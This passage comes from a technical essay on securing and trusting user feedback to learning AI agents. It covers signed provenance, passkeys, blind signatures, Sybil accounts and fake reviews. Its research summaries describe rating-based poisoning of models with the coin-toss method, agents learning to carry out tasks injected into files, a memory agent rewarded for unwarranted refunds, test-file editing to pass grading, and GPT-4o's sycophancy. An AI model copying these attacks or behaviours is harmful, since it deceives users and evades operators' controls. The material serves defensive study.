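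A complaint may also pass through several programs before it reaches the learner. Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance protocol records such a path for tasks. When a person approves a task, the protocol signs the person's identity, the permitted scope and the session. Each agent that passes the task on adds an entry, and the signature on that entry covers everything before it. Changing, removing or inserting an earlier entry therefore breaks the later signatures. In the current version, a single key signs all the entries, so the signatures show that the key's holder recorded a step but not which agent took it.

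The protocol prevents replay by tying approval to one session and a time limit, 24 hours by default. This wouldn't be strict enough for ratings, because someone could reuse one thumbs-up for every reply in the session. Each rating would need its own nonce and output hash. The protocol also doesn't check whether an agent's summary of its work is accurate. If a support agent shortened "60 days for members" to "60 days", every signature would still be valid, though an investigator could find the entry where "for members" was dropped.

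### Keeping what an agent learns apart from what it may do

Signatures can also limit the harm from undetected bad feedback. In *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), the operator writes down the agent's task, its forbidden effects and the upper limit of its authority. A hash of this document becomes the agent's identity. The weights, memory and skills are outside the hash and can change freely. A gate compares the effect of every proposed action with the limit. To raise the limit, the operator must sign the current identity, the old and new documents, a reason, the time and a nonce, so nobody can reuse the signature for another change.

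For a run of *n* checks, Qin and colleagues prove that

P(the agent exceeds its authority) ≤ δ_gate(*n*) + δ_software + δ_hash

The bound's three terms are the chances that the gate misjudges an effect, that something bypasses the software, and that someone breaks the cryptography. What the agent has learned doesn't appear in the bound, so poisoned lessons can't raise it. However, the first term has to cover any action a poisoned agent might propose, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable gate for completely open-ended actions.

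The researchers tested the gate on two small models that were under pressure to pass failing software tests. Without the gate, the models tried to edit the files used to grade them in 27% and 31% of runs, and in all 12 runs on each model's worst task. With the gate, no such edit went through. The researchers also tried 32 disguised attacks. A gate that checked actions by name allowed 75% of them, while one that traced which file each action opened allowed none.

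This would stop bad feedback from teaching the camping shop's agent to issue refunds without permission. It wouldn't stop the agent from promising everyone 60 days, because the agent is allowed to send chat messages whatever they contain. To prevent that, the shop would have to treat a change to shared lessons as an action that needs the returns team's signature.

### Stolen keys, compromised devices and pasted text

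Anyone who steals a key can sign as its owner, and the signatures will pass every check. Keys stored in ordinary files are easy to steal. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Secure hardware prevents copying because it signs data without releasing the key. If an attacker clones a key anyway, a counter in each signature can reveal the clone, since both copies will eventually use the same number. The operator can then cancel the key and list everything signed with it since the theft. Undoing what the agent learned from those records is harder (see the section on lasting changes).

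Malicious software on the customer's computer could misuse the key without copying it, by showing her a thumbs-down and asking the hardware to sign a thumbs-up. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature, as Ganesan concedes. An attacker with administrator rights can also defeat checks in software. A second device with its own screen helps if it displays the reply and the rating before signing, because the attacker then has to compromise both devices. But few customers would use a second device for an ordinary rating.

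Signing doesn't help with text that the customer pastes into the chat, because her valid signature covers everything she sends. Kodathala found a similar limit in a test on banking tasks, where the malicious instructions had the user's own authority. The gateway blocked all seven harmful calls by using a list of approved payees rather than signatures. For feedback, the simplest remedy is still to take the verdict only from the rating button.

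### When an agent can press the rating button

An agent that operates the user's browser is harder to exclude. The customer might ask her assistant to arrange the return, and the assistant, logged in as her, could also rate the shop's agent. A browser agent could even rate its own work if the button for rating it is on a page it controls. The server would receive a click from the user's session, and if the browser signed every click automatically, the record would pass all the checks.

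Preventing this requires a key that the agent can't reach and evidence that a person was present. Passkeys, which many websites accept in place of passwords, can provide both. A passkey is a key pair for one website, often held in secure hardware. The website sends a challenge, and the device signs it after the user makes a gesture, such as touching a sensor. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2023), the standard for passkeys, requires the device to ensure that no operation takes place without the user's consent. The signed data includes a presence flag, which means that somebody made the gesture, and a verification flag, which means that the device also checked a fingerprint or PIN. An agent that controls only the browser can press the button on the page but can't touch the sensor.

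A passkey login signs a challenge, not a document, as Corbado's *passkey signing* points out. But the website chooses the challenge and can set it to the digest of the feedback record. Ganesan uses this technique for written permissions and notes that it requires no change to existing devices.

Ganesan's own design keeps separate keys for each agent in secure hardware, where a program that the agent cannot alter controls their use. A named person signs a permission specifying the services and actions for which the agent may use its keys. Every signature has two flags, which record whether the agent acted within its permission and whether a person approved that particular action. To record an approval, the person's phone displays the action and signs its digest. Nobody has built the full system yet. If a feedback system adopted the flags, the shop could still accept a rating from the customer's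 assistant without mistaking it for the customer's own.

A gesture proves that someone was there but not that they read what they approved. The usual passkey prompt shows the website's name but not the verdict, so an agent could request a rating when the user expects to log in. Displaying the verdict on a separate device helps, but people who receive many requests tend to stop reading them. For this reason, Ganesan limits approvals to selected actions and says the design still needs user studies.

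If the shop asked for a touch with every thumbs-up, it would probably lose most of its ratings. It makes more sense to require one for corrections that change the agent for everyone, and to give ordinary clicks less influence. Implicit feedback can't be confirmed this way. When a programmer keeps an edit in Cursor, the editor could sign a report of it, but the signature would identify the program and not the person.

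The designs would need these changes before they could authenticate feedback:

| Design | Status | Main change for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | Working software | Cover the judged reply and the verdict |
| Human Delegation Provenance | Working software, draft standard | Add a nonce and an output hash to each verdict |
| Agent Authenticator | Design only | Treat a rating as an action that needs human approval |
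| Governed Individuation | Research code | Require a signature for changes to shared lessons |

### Proving eligibility without a name

A signed record permanently ties a person to an opinion, which can be sensitive. For example, a patient who rates a medical assistant's answer may reveal an illness. Public-key signatures make a leak more damaging because anyone can confirm that the rating is authentic. With a MAC, outsiders can't rule out that the operator forged the rating. Dalugoda warns that such signed records may count as personal data under European law.

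Deleting a record can also conflict with keeping the log intact. Kodathala's gateway erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their digests, so the chain can still be verified. However, someone could recover a short comment by hashing likely phrases until one matched its digest. To prevent this, the operator could add a random number to each comment before hashing it, then erase that number along with the content.

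A blind signature lets the shop confirm that a rater is eligible without learning who she is. The shop signs a token without seeing its content, and later recognises its signature without knowing whose token it was. The following example uses arithmetic modulo 33, which keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The shop publishes the exponent 3 and keeps the exponent 7 secret. Raising a number to the power 7 and then to the power 3 gives back the original number.

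1. The customer's software creates a key pair for a single rating and hashes the public key. Suppose the result is 5. It chooses a random number, 2, and sends the shop 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
2. The shop confirms that she is a customer and hasn't used up her allowance of, say, ten tokens a month. It signs the 7 by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28.
3. Her software divides 28 by its random number and gets 14, which is the shop's signature on the original 5.
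4. Later, without logging in, she signs a rating with the one-time key and attaches the public key and the 14. The shop computes 14³, which leaves 5, and accepts the rating if that key is new.

The shop signed a 7 and later received a 5 and a 14. Because it never saw the random number, it cannot link the 5 and the 14 to the 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. The one-time key also protects the record from alteration and replay, just as the customer's permanent key would.

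Similar tokens are already widely used. According to Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), Apple's devices have received limited batches of one-time tokens since 2022, and websites can accept them without being able to link a person's visits. The tokens rely on device attestation, a proof that the hardware runs approved software. Mozilla objects that this leaves the manufacturer in control of the user's device. To avoid this, the shop could base eligibility on purchases, but it still wouldn't know whether two accounts belonged to the same person.

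*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a related system that limits each automated visitor's requests to a website without identifying the visitor. The system would need to be adapted to carry verdicts.

Anonymity conflicts with binding feedback to an output. If only one customer took part in conversation 9056, a rating of the agent's third reply identifies her, even if the token hides her name. To keep her anonymous, the rating would have to refer to something many people saw, such as the agent's standard answer about returns. Timing can also identify her if she uses a token a minute after receiving it, when few others are doing the same.

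### What anonymity costs when something goes wrong

The operator also loses the ability to trace bad feedback to its source. Rescorla and Barnes note in the April 2026 version of their proposal that it can't support blocklists or audits of a visitor's behaviour, because both depend on the visitor's identity.

Suppose 1,000 accounts each submit ten ratings in a month, and the shop later discovers that 50 were fake. It could find and remove their 500 ratings if the accounts had used permanent keys. With anonymous tokens, it knows that 5% of the 10,000 ratings came from fake accounts but not which ones, so it must keep them all or discard them all. It could refuse new tokens to the fake accounts, but any unspent tokens would still work. The monthly allowance limits how much damage each account can do before anyone notices.

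Changing the signing key every week instead of every month would let the shop discard one week's ratings rather than a month's, but each rater would then be anonymous among fewer people. A customer who keeps her one-time key can withdraw her rating by signing a request with it, but the shop has no equivalent way to remove the ratings of someone who doesn't cooperate.

Permanent pseudonyms are a compromise between anonymity and traceability. A customer can sign all her ratings at this shop with one key and use a different key elsewhere, and the shop can store the key without her name. The shop can remove everything signed with a key that was used for bad feedback, but a long history of ratings may reveal who she is. Anonymous tokens are a reasonable choice for ordinary ratings with little individual influence. A correction that changes the agent for every customer should be signed with a key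 that the shop can trace to a person, because someone may have to be held responsible for it.

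## Genuine feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

A customer of the camping shop can sign every rating with her own key, attach each one to the right reply, and still want the agent to learn something false. Other customers can teach it something false without meaning to. A signed feedback record won't reveal either problem, because everything in it is accurate.

### A hostile user with an ordinary account

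*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how a user can plant a falsehood in a model through the rating button. Users can't write the model's answers, so they can approve a false claim only if the model makes one. The attacker therefore tells the model to toss a coin and reply with one of two statements, one true and one false, and gives a thumbs-up when the false one comes out. The feedback is genuine, since the model produced the statement and a real user approved of it.

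Earlier attacks required more access. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor in a model by poisoning the human feedback used to train it. Baumgärtner et al. and Fu et al. studied similar attacks in 2024. Hillel et al. point out that work on poisoned preferences typically assumes an attacker who controls both the question and the answer, whereas their own attacker chooses only the prompt and the rating.

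Their main example was a fictional animal, the wag. One statement described it as a jungle animal from Africa, and the other said no such species exists. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and two small open models gave it 47% and 68% of the time, so it is easy to get a model to produce the falsehood. The researchers then used a program to simulate the attacker's conversations. It assembled prompts, answers and ratings into training records and mixed them with ordinary feedback.

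### How one rating changes the weights

Most of the experiments used a training method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for feedback that says only whether an answer was good or bad, which is cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons between two answers. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y* and a rating *f* of +1 or −1, training tries to reduce

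loss = 1 − σ(*f* × β × (*r* − *z*₀))

where

*r* = log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

Here π₀ is the model before this training and π is the model now, so *r* measures how much more likely the answer has become. The reference point *z*₀ is the average of *r* over the answers the model now gives. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. A thumbs-up rewards the model for making an answer more likely than before, relative to its other answers, and a thumbs-down rewards the opposite.

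Before training, *r* and *z*₀ are both 0, so the loss for any rating is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. Suppose the user approves of the false statement and training doubles its probability while *z*₀ stays at 0. Then *r* rises to log 2 (about 0.69), and the loss falls to 0.483 when β is 0.1, as in these experiments.

Hillel and colleagues attribute the strength of their attack to *r* being near zero for the prompts they chose. This can't be the whole explanation, because *r* is zero for every answer at the start, whether or not the model was certain of it. KTO does react most strongly when *r* is close to *z*₀, and Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's effect on the weights approaches zero as the gap between *r* and *z*₀ grows, provided that another part of the calculation stays bounded.

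The rest comes from the way a model's probabilities respond to training. Treat the choice between the two statements as a single step, in which the model picks the false one with probability *p*, and suppose the attacker rates every answer. A thumbs-up for the false statement increases its lead over the true one in proportion to 1 − *p*. A thumbs-down for the true statement increases the same lead in proportion to *p*. The average push per rating is therefore proportional to

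*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0.5 when the model is evenly split and 0.02 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so the coin toss makes each conversation 25 times as effective. A statement the model rarely makes would get a bigger push when it did appear, but the attacker would have to wait a long time for it. Approving a statement the model nearly always makes changes almost nothing. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) gives a related result for reinforcement learning: the expected update for a prompt is close to zero whenever its rewards vary little, even if they are all low.

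### What the models learned

After training, the researchers asked the model about the planted subject without the coin toss. In the multiple-choice tests, it had to pick one of two statements. In the open-ended tests, it answered freely, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the falsehood.

| Test | Attacker's examples in training | False or insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional animal, multiple choice | None | 5% |
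| Same, coin toss only | 200 of 2,000 | 51% |
| Same, coin toss followed by the real question | 200 of 2,000 | 65% |
| Same, attacker writes the training examples directly | 200 of 2,000 | 97% |
| False financial news, multiple choice | None | 34% |
| Same | 100 added to 10,000 clean | 73% |
| Insecure code, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code, open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
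| False facts, open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

A model that guesses between two options will pick the false one half the time, so the rise from 5% to 51% shows that the model stopped rejecting the fictional animal, but not that it had a settled belief in it. Adding the question "What is a wag?" to the coin toss worked better, probably because it tied the rewarded answer to the question that later users would ask. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who watched only that score would not have noticed the change.

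False facts rarely appeared in free answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them the attacker's, the model went back to its earlier answers. To reach the 16% in the last row, the attacker had to supply half of 10,000 training examples, far more than one user normally could. But when the attacker rewarded insecure code that skips the check of a website's security certificate, 60% of the model's free answers then skipped it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it can already write is easier than making it contradict facts it has learned.

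The attack was also much weaker with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of answers in which one was preferred. With 200 poisoned pairs in 2,000, the figure for the fictional animal was 11% in multiple choice and 5% in free answers. It is unclear from the paper whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11% is far below 51% in either case. The effects do suggest that the vulnerability isn't unique to KTO.

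All the trained models were open models with about seven billion parameters. The study used GPT-5 only in the coin-toss test, so it doesn't show how much such ratings would change a frontier model, or whether a company's filters would remove them first.

### Why a large crowd of honest users may not help

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The 100 false-news examples were about 1% of the total, but they raised the rate from 34% to 73%. A single user's tiny share of each Cursor batch may therefore offer less protection than it seemed to.

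A different kind of attack provides stronger evidence for the same pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch at four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

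The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The backdoor in that case made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. However, the attacker in these experiments wrote training text directly and used a trigger. The coin-toss attacker does neither, so we can't apply the figure of 250 to ratings.

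Hillel and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Every poisoned example pushes the model in the same direction, while honest ratings of recipes and spreadsheets push it in unrelated directions and so cancel very little of the poison's effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that when people disagree about two answers to the same prompt, KTO with its default settings moves the model towards the majority's choice. If the attacker is the only person who has rated an answer about wags, she is the majority. The operator could presumably outweigh her only with ratings that contradict hers on the same subject, not with more ratings of everything else.

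Souly and colleagues found that another backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone. A planted claim might fade in the same way if an agent keeps learning from honest users. But the attacker could repeat the claim later, unless the operator limits how much one person can contribute.

### Praise for doing what a file says

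A user can weaken an agent's defences by sincerely thanking it for correct work. Suppose she asks her assistant to read a file and complete the task described in it, and thanks it when it does. The assistant could learn either "do what a file says when the user asks for it" or "do what a file says", because every conversation of this kind fits both rules.

*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the second lesson authorization conflation and tests for it in two phases with the OpenClaw assistant. In the adaptation phase, simulated users asked the agent to read a file, email or chat post and carry out the task in it. They thanked the agent when it succeeded and corrected it when it missed something. In the test phase, the user asked only for a report or summary of a new text, but an outsider had added a similar task to it, such as creating a file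 or adding someone to a chat channel. A program then checked whether the file existed or the person had joined.

The researchers compared the agent before and after adaptation under two learning systems. OpenClaw-RL changes the agent's weights, while MetaClaw writes skills and leaves the weights unchanged. Each test covered five kinds of task. The outsider never intervened in the training.

| Learning system and model | Injected tasks carried out before | After | Rise, in points |
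|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | 18.5% | 17.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% | 46.5% | 39.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, Inkling-Small | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.0 |
| Skills, Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 19.2% | 17.8 |
| Skills, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 53.5% | 48.8 |
| Skills, GPT-OSS-20B | 11.0% | 38.5% | 27.5 |
| Skills, Inkling-Small | 2.2% | 16.2% | 14.0 |

(One rise differs by a tenth from the other columns because of rounding.)

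The average rose for every model, by 3.0 to 39.3 points under reinforcement learning and by 14.0 to 48.8 points under skill evolution. Twelve conversations were enough to write each set of skills.

The size of the rise depended heavily on the order of the agent's training tasks. The table shows the first of three orders. In the other two, the rises were 0.7 to 10.8 points under reinforcement learning and 4.3 to 66.7 under skill evolution. GPT-OSS-120B's rise of 39.3 points shrank to 10.8 in one and 0.8 in the other. All 21 comparisons showed a rise, so the effect appears to be real, but the table's figures for reinforcement learning in particular are a poor guide to its usual size.

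An operator who checked only whether the agent delivered its summaries could easily mistake the change for progress and promote the agent. In one email task, skill evolution raised the share of summaries that GPT-OSS-20B delivered from 44.2% to 97.5%, but the same agent added a colleague to a channel without permission in 62.5% of conversations.

### The missing counterexample

To find the cause, Wang, Liu and colleagues varied the feedback while Qwen3.8-27B learned skills for one file task.

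| Feedback during adaptation | Injected tasks carried out afterwards |
|---|---|
| No learning | 0.0% |
| Thanks for completing the requested task | 35.8% |
| Criticism for completing it | 0.0% |
| Thanks for reading files that contain no task | 0.0% |
| Thanks for completing requested tasks, and for reading files that contain no task | 35.0% |
| Thanks for completing requested tasks, and for leaving unrequested ones alone | 5.8% |

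The last two rows used the same number of conversations and the same passages. Doubling the number of conversations with ordinary reading tasks changed almost nothing, because those files contained no task and both rules predicted the same behaviour. The rate fell only when the added files contained tasks the user hadn't requested and the agent was thanked for ignoring them. Those conversations fit only the correct rule. Extra feedback about wags would presumably need to be just as specific.

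The skills show how the condition disappeared. In one library for GPT-OSS-120B, seven of the 17 skills that reached the agent directed it to carry out the instructions in a file. Eight more were about other matters but included examples of the agent doing so. None required the user's permission, and the agent carried out 87.5% of the injected tasks. Examples alone could have this effect. Qwen3.8-27B reached 45% in the same task with six skills about the format and tone of its replies, all of which happened to include examples of the agent creating a file.

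The lesson also carried over to more serious actions. The researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B seven such skills and 27 harmful instructions, such as deleting files and inventing calendar events. The model carried them out in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 without the skills. The 27 instructions had passed an initial screening, so the rate may be lower for harmful instructions in general.

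A standard defence, delimiting, helped only partly. It marks off outside text, like the highlighting used to protect prompt optimisers, and tells the model not to follow instructions there unless the user asks it to. For two agents that had learned to follow instructions in files, it reduced the attack success rate from 95.0% to 37.5% after reinforcement learning and from 97.5% to 47.5% after skill evolution. Before adaptation, the same model had followed none of these instructions. In the remaining failures, the agent reported that it had created a file "as requested", although the user had asked only what an existing file said. The markers showed where the text came from, but the agent had learned to treat tasks it found in files as part of the user's request.

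### A refund and a good rating

Sometimes a single rating is enough to teach an agent the wrong lesson. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored past conversations and their ratings in memory. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. In the logs, they found that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It had concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

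The customer's rating was honest, since he was pleased to get the money, and it was attached to the right conversation. But he was rating his own treatment, and the agent used that rating to decide how the shop should treat everyone.

One simulated run can't show how often this happens. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new query, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even though this harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked well with earlier patients. Without the histories, no model did this. The researchers had designed the histories to make the shortcut tempting, so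 the 60% figure measures how susceptible the models were and is little guide to ordinary use.

Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced their average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%, even though they still had the same misleading histories.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

Honest ratings from a very large number of people can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

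Invented figures show how this could happen without a single dishonest rating. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the honest reply scores

0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

and the flattering reply scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering reply wins as soon as *w* exceeds one third. The users' opinions are the same on both sides of that line, and only the weight that the operator gives them has changed.

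OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its prepared tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it in an A/B test. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it probably shared the flaw in the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

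OpenAI's early assessment did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The changes also involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a user who enjoys praise for a bad plan may press thumbs-up long before the plan fails.

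### What a better record of scope could fix

In each of these cases, the feedback was good evidence of something, and the learning system took it as evidence of something else.

| Case | What the feedback showed | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | The user approved of one of two supplied statements | The statement is true |
| Task in a file | The user wanted this task done | Do the tasks found in files |
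| Refund | The customer was pleased | Refunds are good service |
| Flattery | Users liked the reply at the time | Agreement makes a better reply |

Recording scope more precisely would help most with the task in the file. The system could record that the user had asked for the task and keep that condition in the lesson. Four of the 60 skill libraries in Wang, Liu and colleagues' main experiment contained a rule to ask the user first. With those libraries, the agent carried out none of the injected tasks and still completed at least 94.4% of the tasks users requested.

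But storing the condition isn't enough. The learning systems in these experiments had the whole conversation, including the user's request, and most of them still lost the condition. Where a skill states the condition also matters. In the test with harmful instructions, three of the four skills that reached the agent mentioned the user's request in the line describing when to use them. But their step-by-step procedures didn't check for a request, and the agent followed the procedures regardless.

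When the lesson is stored in a model's weights, nobody can attach a written condition to it. An operator could instead use the record to make counterexamples, by copying a conversation, removing the words that authorised the task, and rewarding the agent for not doing the task. Similar feedback cut the rate to 5.8%, but the researchers tried it only with skills, on one model and one kind of task.

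Against the coin-toss attack, the operator could filter ratings by scope. If the user's own message supplied the answer, her approval shows that the model followed instructions, and the operator could keep that rating out of training about facts. This filter would have removed the examples about wags, but it would also remove honest ratings of translations and corrected essays, where the user supplies most of the text. It also wouldn't catch every version of the attack. In the code experiment, the prompt named only the setting that turns off the security check, and the model wrote the program itself. Finding the problem there requires a person or tool that can recognise insecure code.

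A narrower scope would stop the refund from becoming a general rule, but it wouldn't settle whether the refund was right. The returns team could settle that by checking the lesson against the shop's returns policy. Flattery is harder to check because no policy specifies how much praise is correct. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and letting testers' misgivings block a release even when the ratings look good. Limiting each person's influence wouldn't have prevented the problem, since no small group of raters caused it.

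## Fake accounts in recommender and reputation systems

A person who opens fifty accounts can look like fifty raters. Signatures don't prevent this, because someone with fifty keys can produce fifty valid feedback records. Accounts that one party runs and that pose as independent people are called Sybil identities. Shops, travel sites and marketplaces have dealt with them for decades, and there is far more evidence about ratings on those sites than about feedback to learning agents.

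### Why a network can't count its members

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether computers in a network without a central authority can tell how many separate parties they are dealing with. Such networks often store a file on several computers so that one failure doesn't destroy it, which is pointless if one party secretly runs them all. The computers know each other only through messages. The argument has four steps:

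1. A computer can test newcomers by giving each one a task that uses up a limited resource, such as a puzzle to solve within a minute. The task must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with ten times that participant's resources can therefore pass as ten participants.
2. Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to pass under one name after another, without limit.
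3. A computer could instead accept any newcomer for whom enough existing members vouch. But once an attacker controls that many members, they can vouch for as many further identities as the attacker likes.
4. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can exploit vouching by showing different members different names. With 1,000 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, the attacker can obtain 200 identities.

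Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. An authority that gives each party exactly one identity would solve the problem, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no way to ensure this. In practice, according to the survey, it requires a manual or in-person check, which may be costly.

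The camping shop is a central authority for its own customers because it issues their accounts. But if it asks only for an email address, it certifies only that address, and one person can have hundreds of addresses.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

People can also escape a bad reputation when new identities are easy to create. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* with a game in which strangers meet in pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose two honest players earn 1 each, two cheats earn nothing, and a cheat who meets an honest player earns 2 while the victim loses 1. If names are permanent, other players can refuse to cooperate with a known cheat. If players can change names freely, the cheat can return under a new one and earn 2 in every round.

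A community can prevent this by treating newcomers badly. Established players cheat each newcomer once, and the newcomer has to accept it. Someone who cheats and then returns under a new name now earns 2 and then loses 1, for a total of 1 over two rounds, while an honest established player earns 2. This removes the incentive to cheat, but every honest newcomer also loses 1 on arrival.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium (an arrangement in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour) can sustain significantly more cooperation than these dues do. The proof assumes a large population of players who have finite lives, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. The mistakes matter because they prevent a community from relying on a threat to stop cooperating altogether after a single betrayal, since somebody would soon trigger that threat by accident.

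Charging an entry fee would let newcomers be trusted at once, but it would keep out people who expect to gain little. Alternatively, a trusted issuer could give each person a free pseudonym that they can never replace, using cryptography similar to that behind anonymous tokens.

A rating system that gives little weight to new accounts learns slowly from honest first-time customers, who may notice problems that regular customers no longer see.

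### How fake profiles mislead a recommender

A recommender uses other people's ratings to predict what a person will like. One common method finds the customers whose past ratings most resemble that person's and averages their ratings of a product. An attacker can exploit this by creating accounts with plausible rating histories and using them all to give one product the same rating. Researchers call this profile injection or shilling.

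Suppose the camping shop predicts Anna's rating of a tent from the three customers most similar to her. To measure similarity, it adds up the differences between each customer's ratings and hers for three other products.

| Account | Stove | Lamp | Rucksack | Tent | Difference from Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 2 | 4 | ? | |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Carla | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
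| Dev | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Eve | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Without the fake accounts, the shop averages the ratings of Ben, Carla and Dev and predicts that Anna will give the tent 2.0. With the fake accounts, her three nearest neighbours are Ben and the two fakes, and the prediction rises to 4.0. The tent's ordinary average rises only from 2.5 to 3.3, so personalisation has made the attack more effective.

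The attacker didn't need to know anything about Anna. The fake ratings for the stove, lamp and rucksack are the averages of real customers' ratings, which many shops display, and a profile made of averages is fairly close to many customers' own ratings. This is called an average attack. An attacker without the averages can give high ratings to bestsellers instead, or copy the tastes of one group, such as climbers, to reach only them. Attackers can also use the same methods to make a system recommend a product less often.

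In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), Lam and Riedl found that fake accounts had much less effect on a recommender that compares products than on one that compares customers. Shops can also look for accounts that resemble each other or the average too closely, though an attacker can add random variation. An agent that looks up lessons from similar customers would presumably be vulnerable to fake accounts too.

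### Hotels and refunded purchases

In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier measured the effect of requiring a purchase before someone can post a review. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a stay through its site. Because the researchers couldn't identify individual fakes, they compared the same hotels' reviews on the two sites and checked whether the gap was wider where somebody had more to gain from cheating. An independent hotel with a small owner gains more from a fake review than a hotel in a large chain does, and it has less to lose if someone finds out.

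Compared with the other site, TripAdvisor had relatively more five-star reviews for independent hotels with small owners, and relatively more one- and two-star reviews for the hotels next door to them. The researchers estimated that such an independent hotel had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that its neighbour had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had about 120 reviews on TripAdvisor. These figures don't give the total amount of faking, because the method can't detect faking that was equally common on both sites.

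A seller can get around a purchase requirement by paying for the purchase. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) describes private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. The reviewer bought the product, left a five-star review and received a refund from the seller. Amazon's records therefore showed a purchase by a real person. On a typical day, the researchers found about 23 such groups, with an average of 16,000 members each.

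The researchers followed about 1,500 of the products. Ratings rose while the sellers were recruiting and fell after they stopped, when the share of one-star reviews increased. This suggests that many of the products were poor and that later buyers felt misled. A temporary change in Amazon's policy allowed them to show that the manipulation also caused a large increase in sales. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but took more than 100 days on average.

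The signed receipt that would prove a customer had used the camping shop's agent has the same weakness. It would block feedback from people who never used the agent, but not from a real customer paid by a competitor.

### Rigging the votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a model with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability

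*e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

and it chooses all the scores together so that they fit all the votes.

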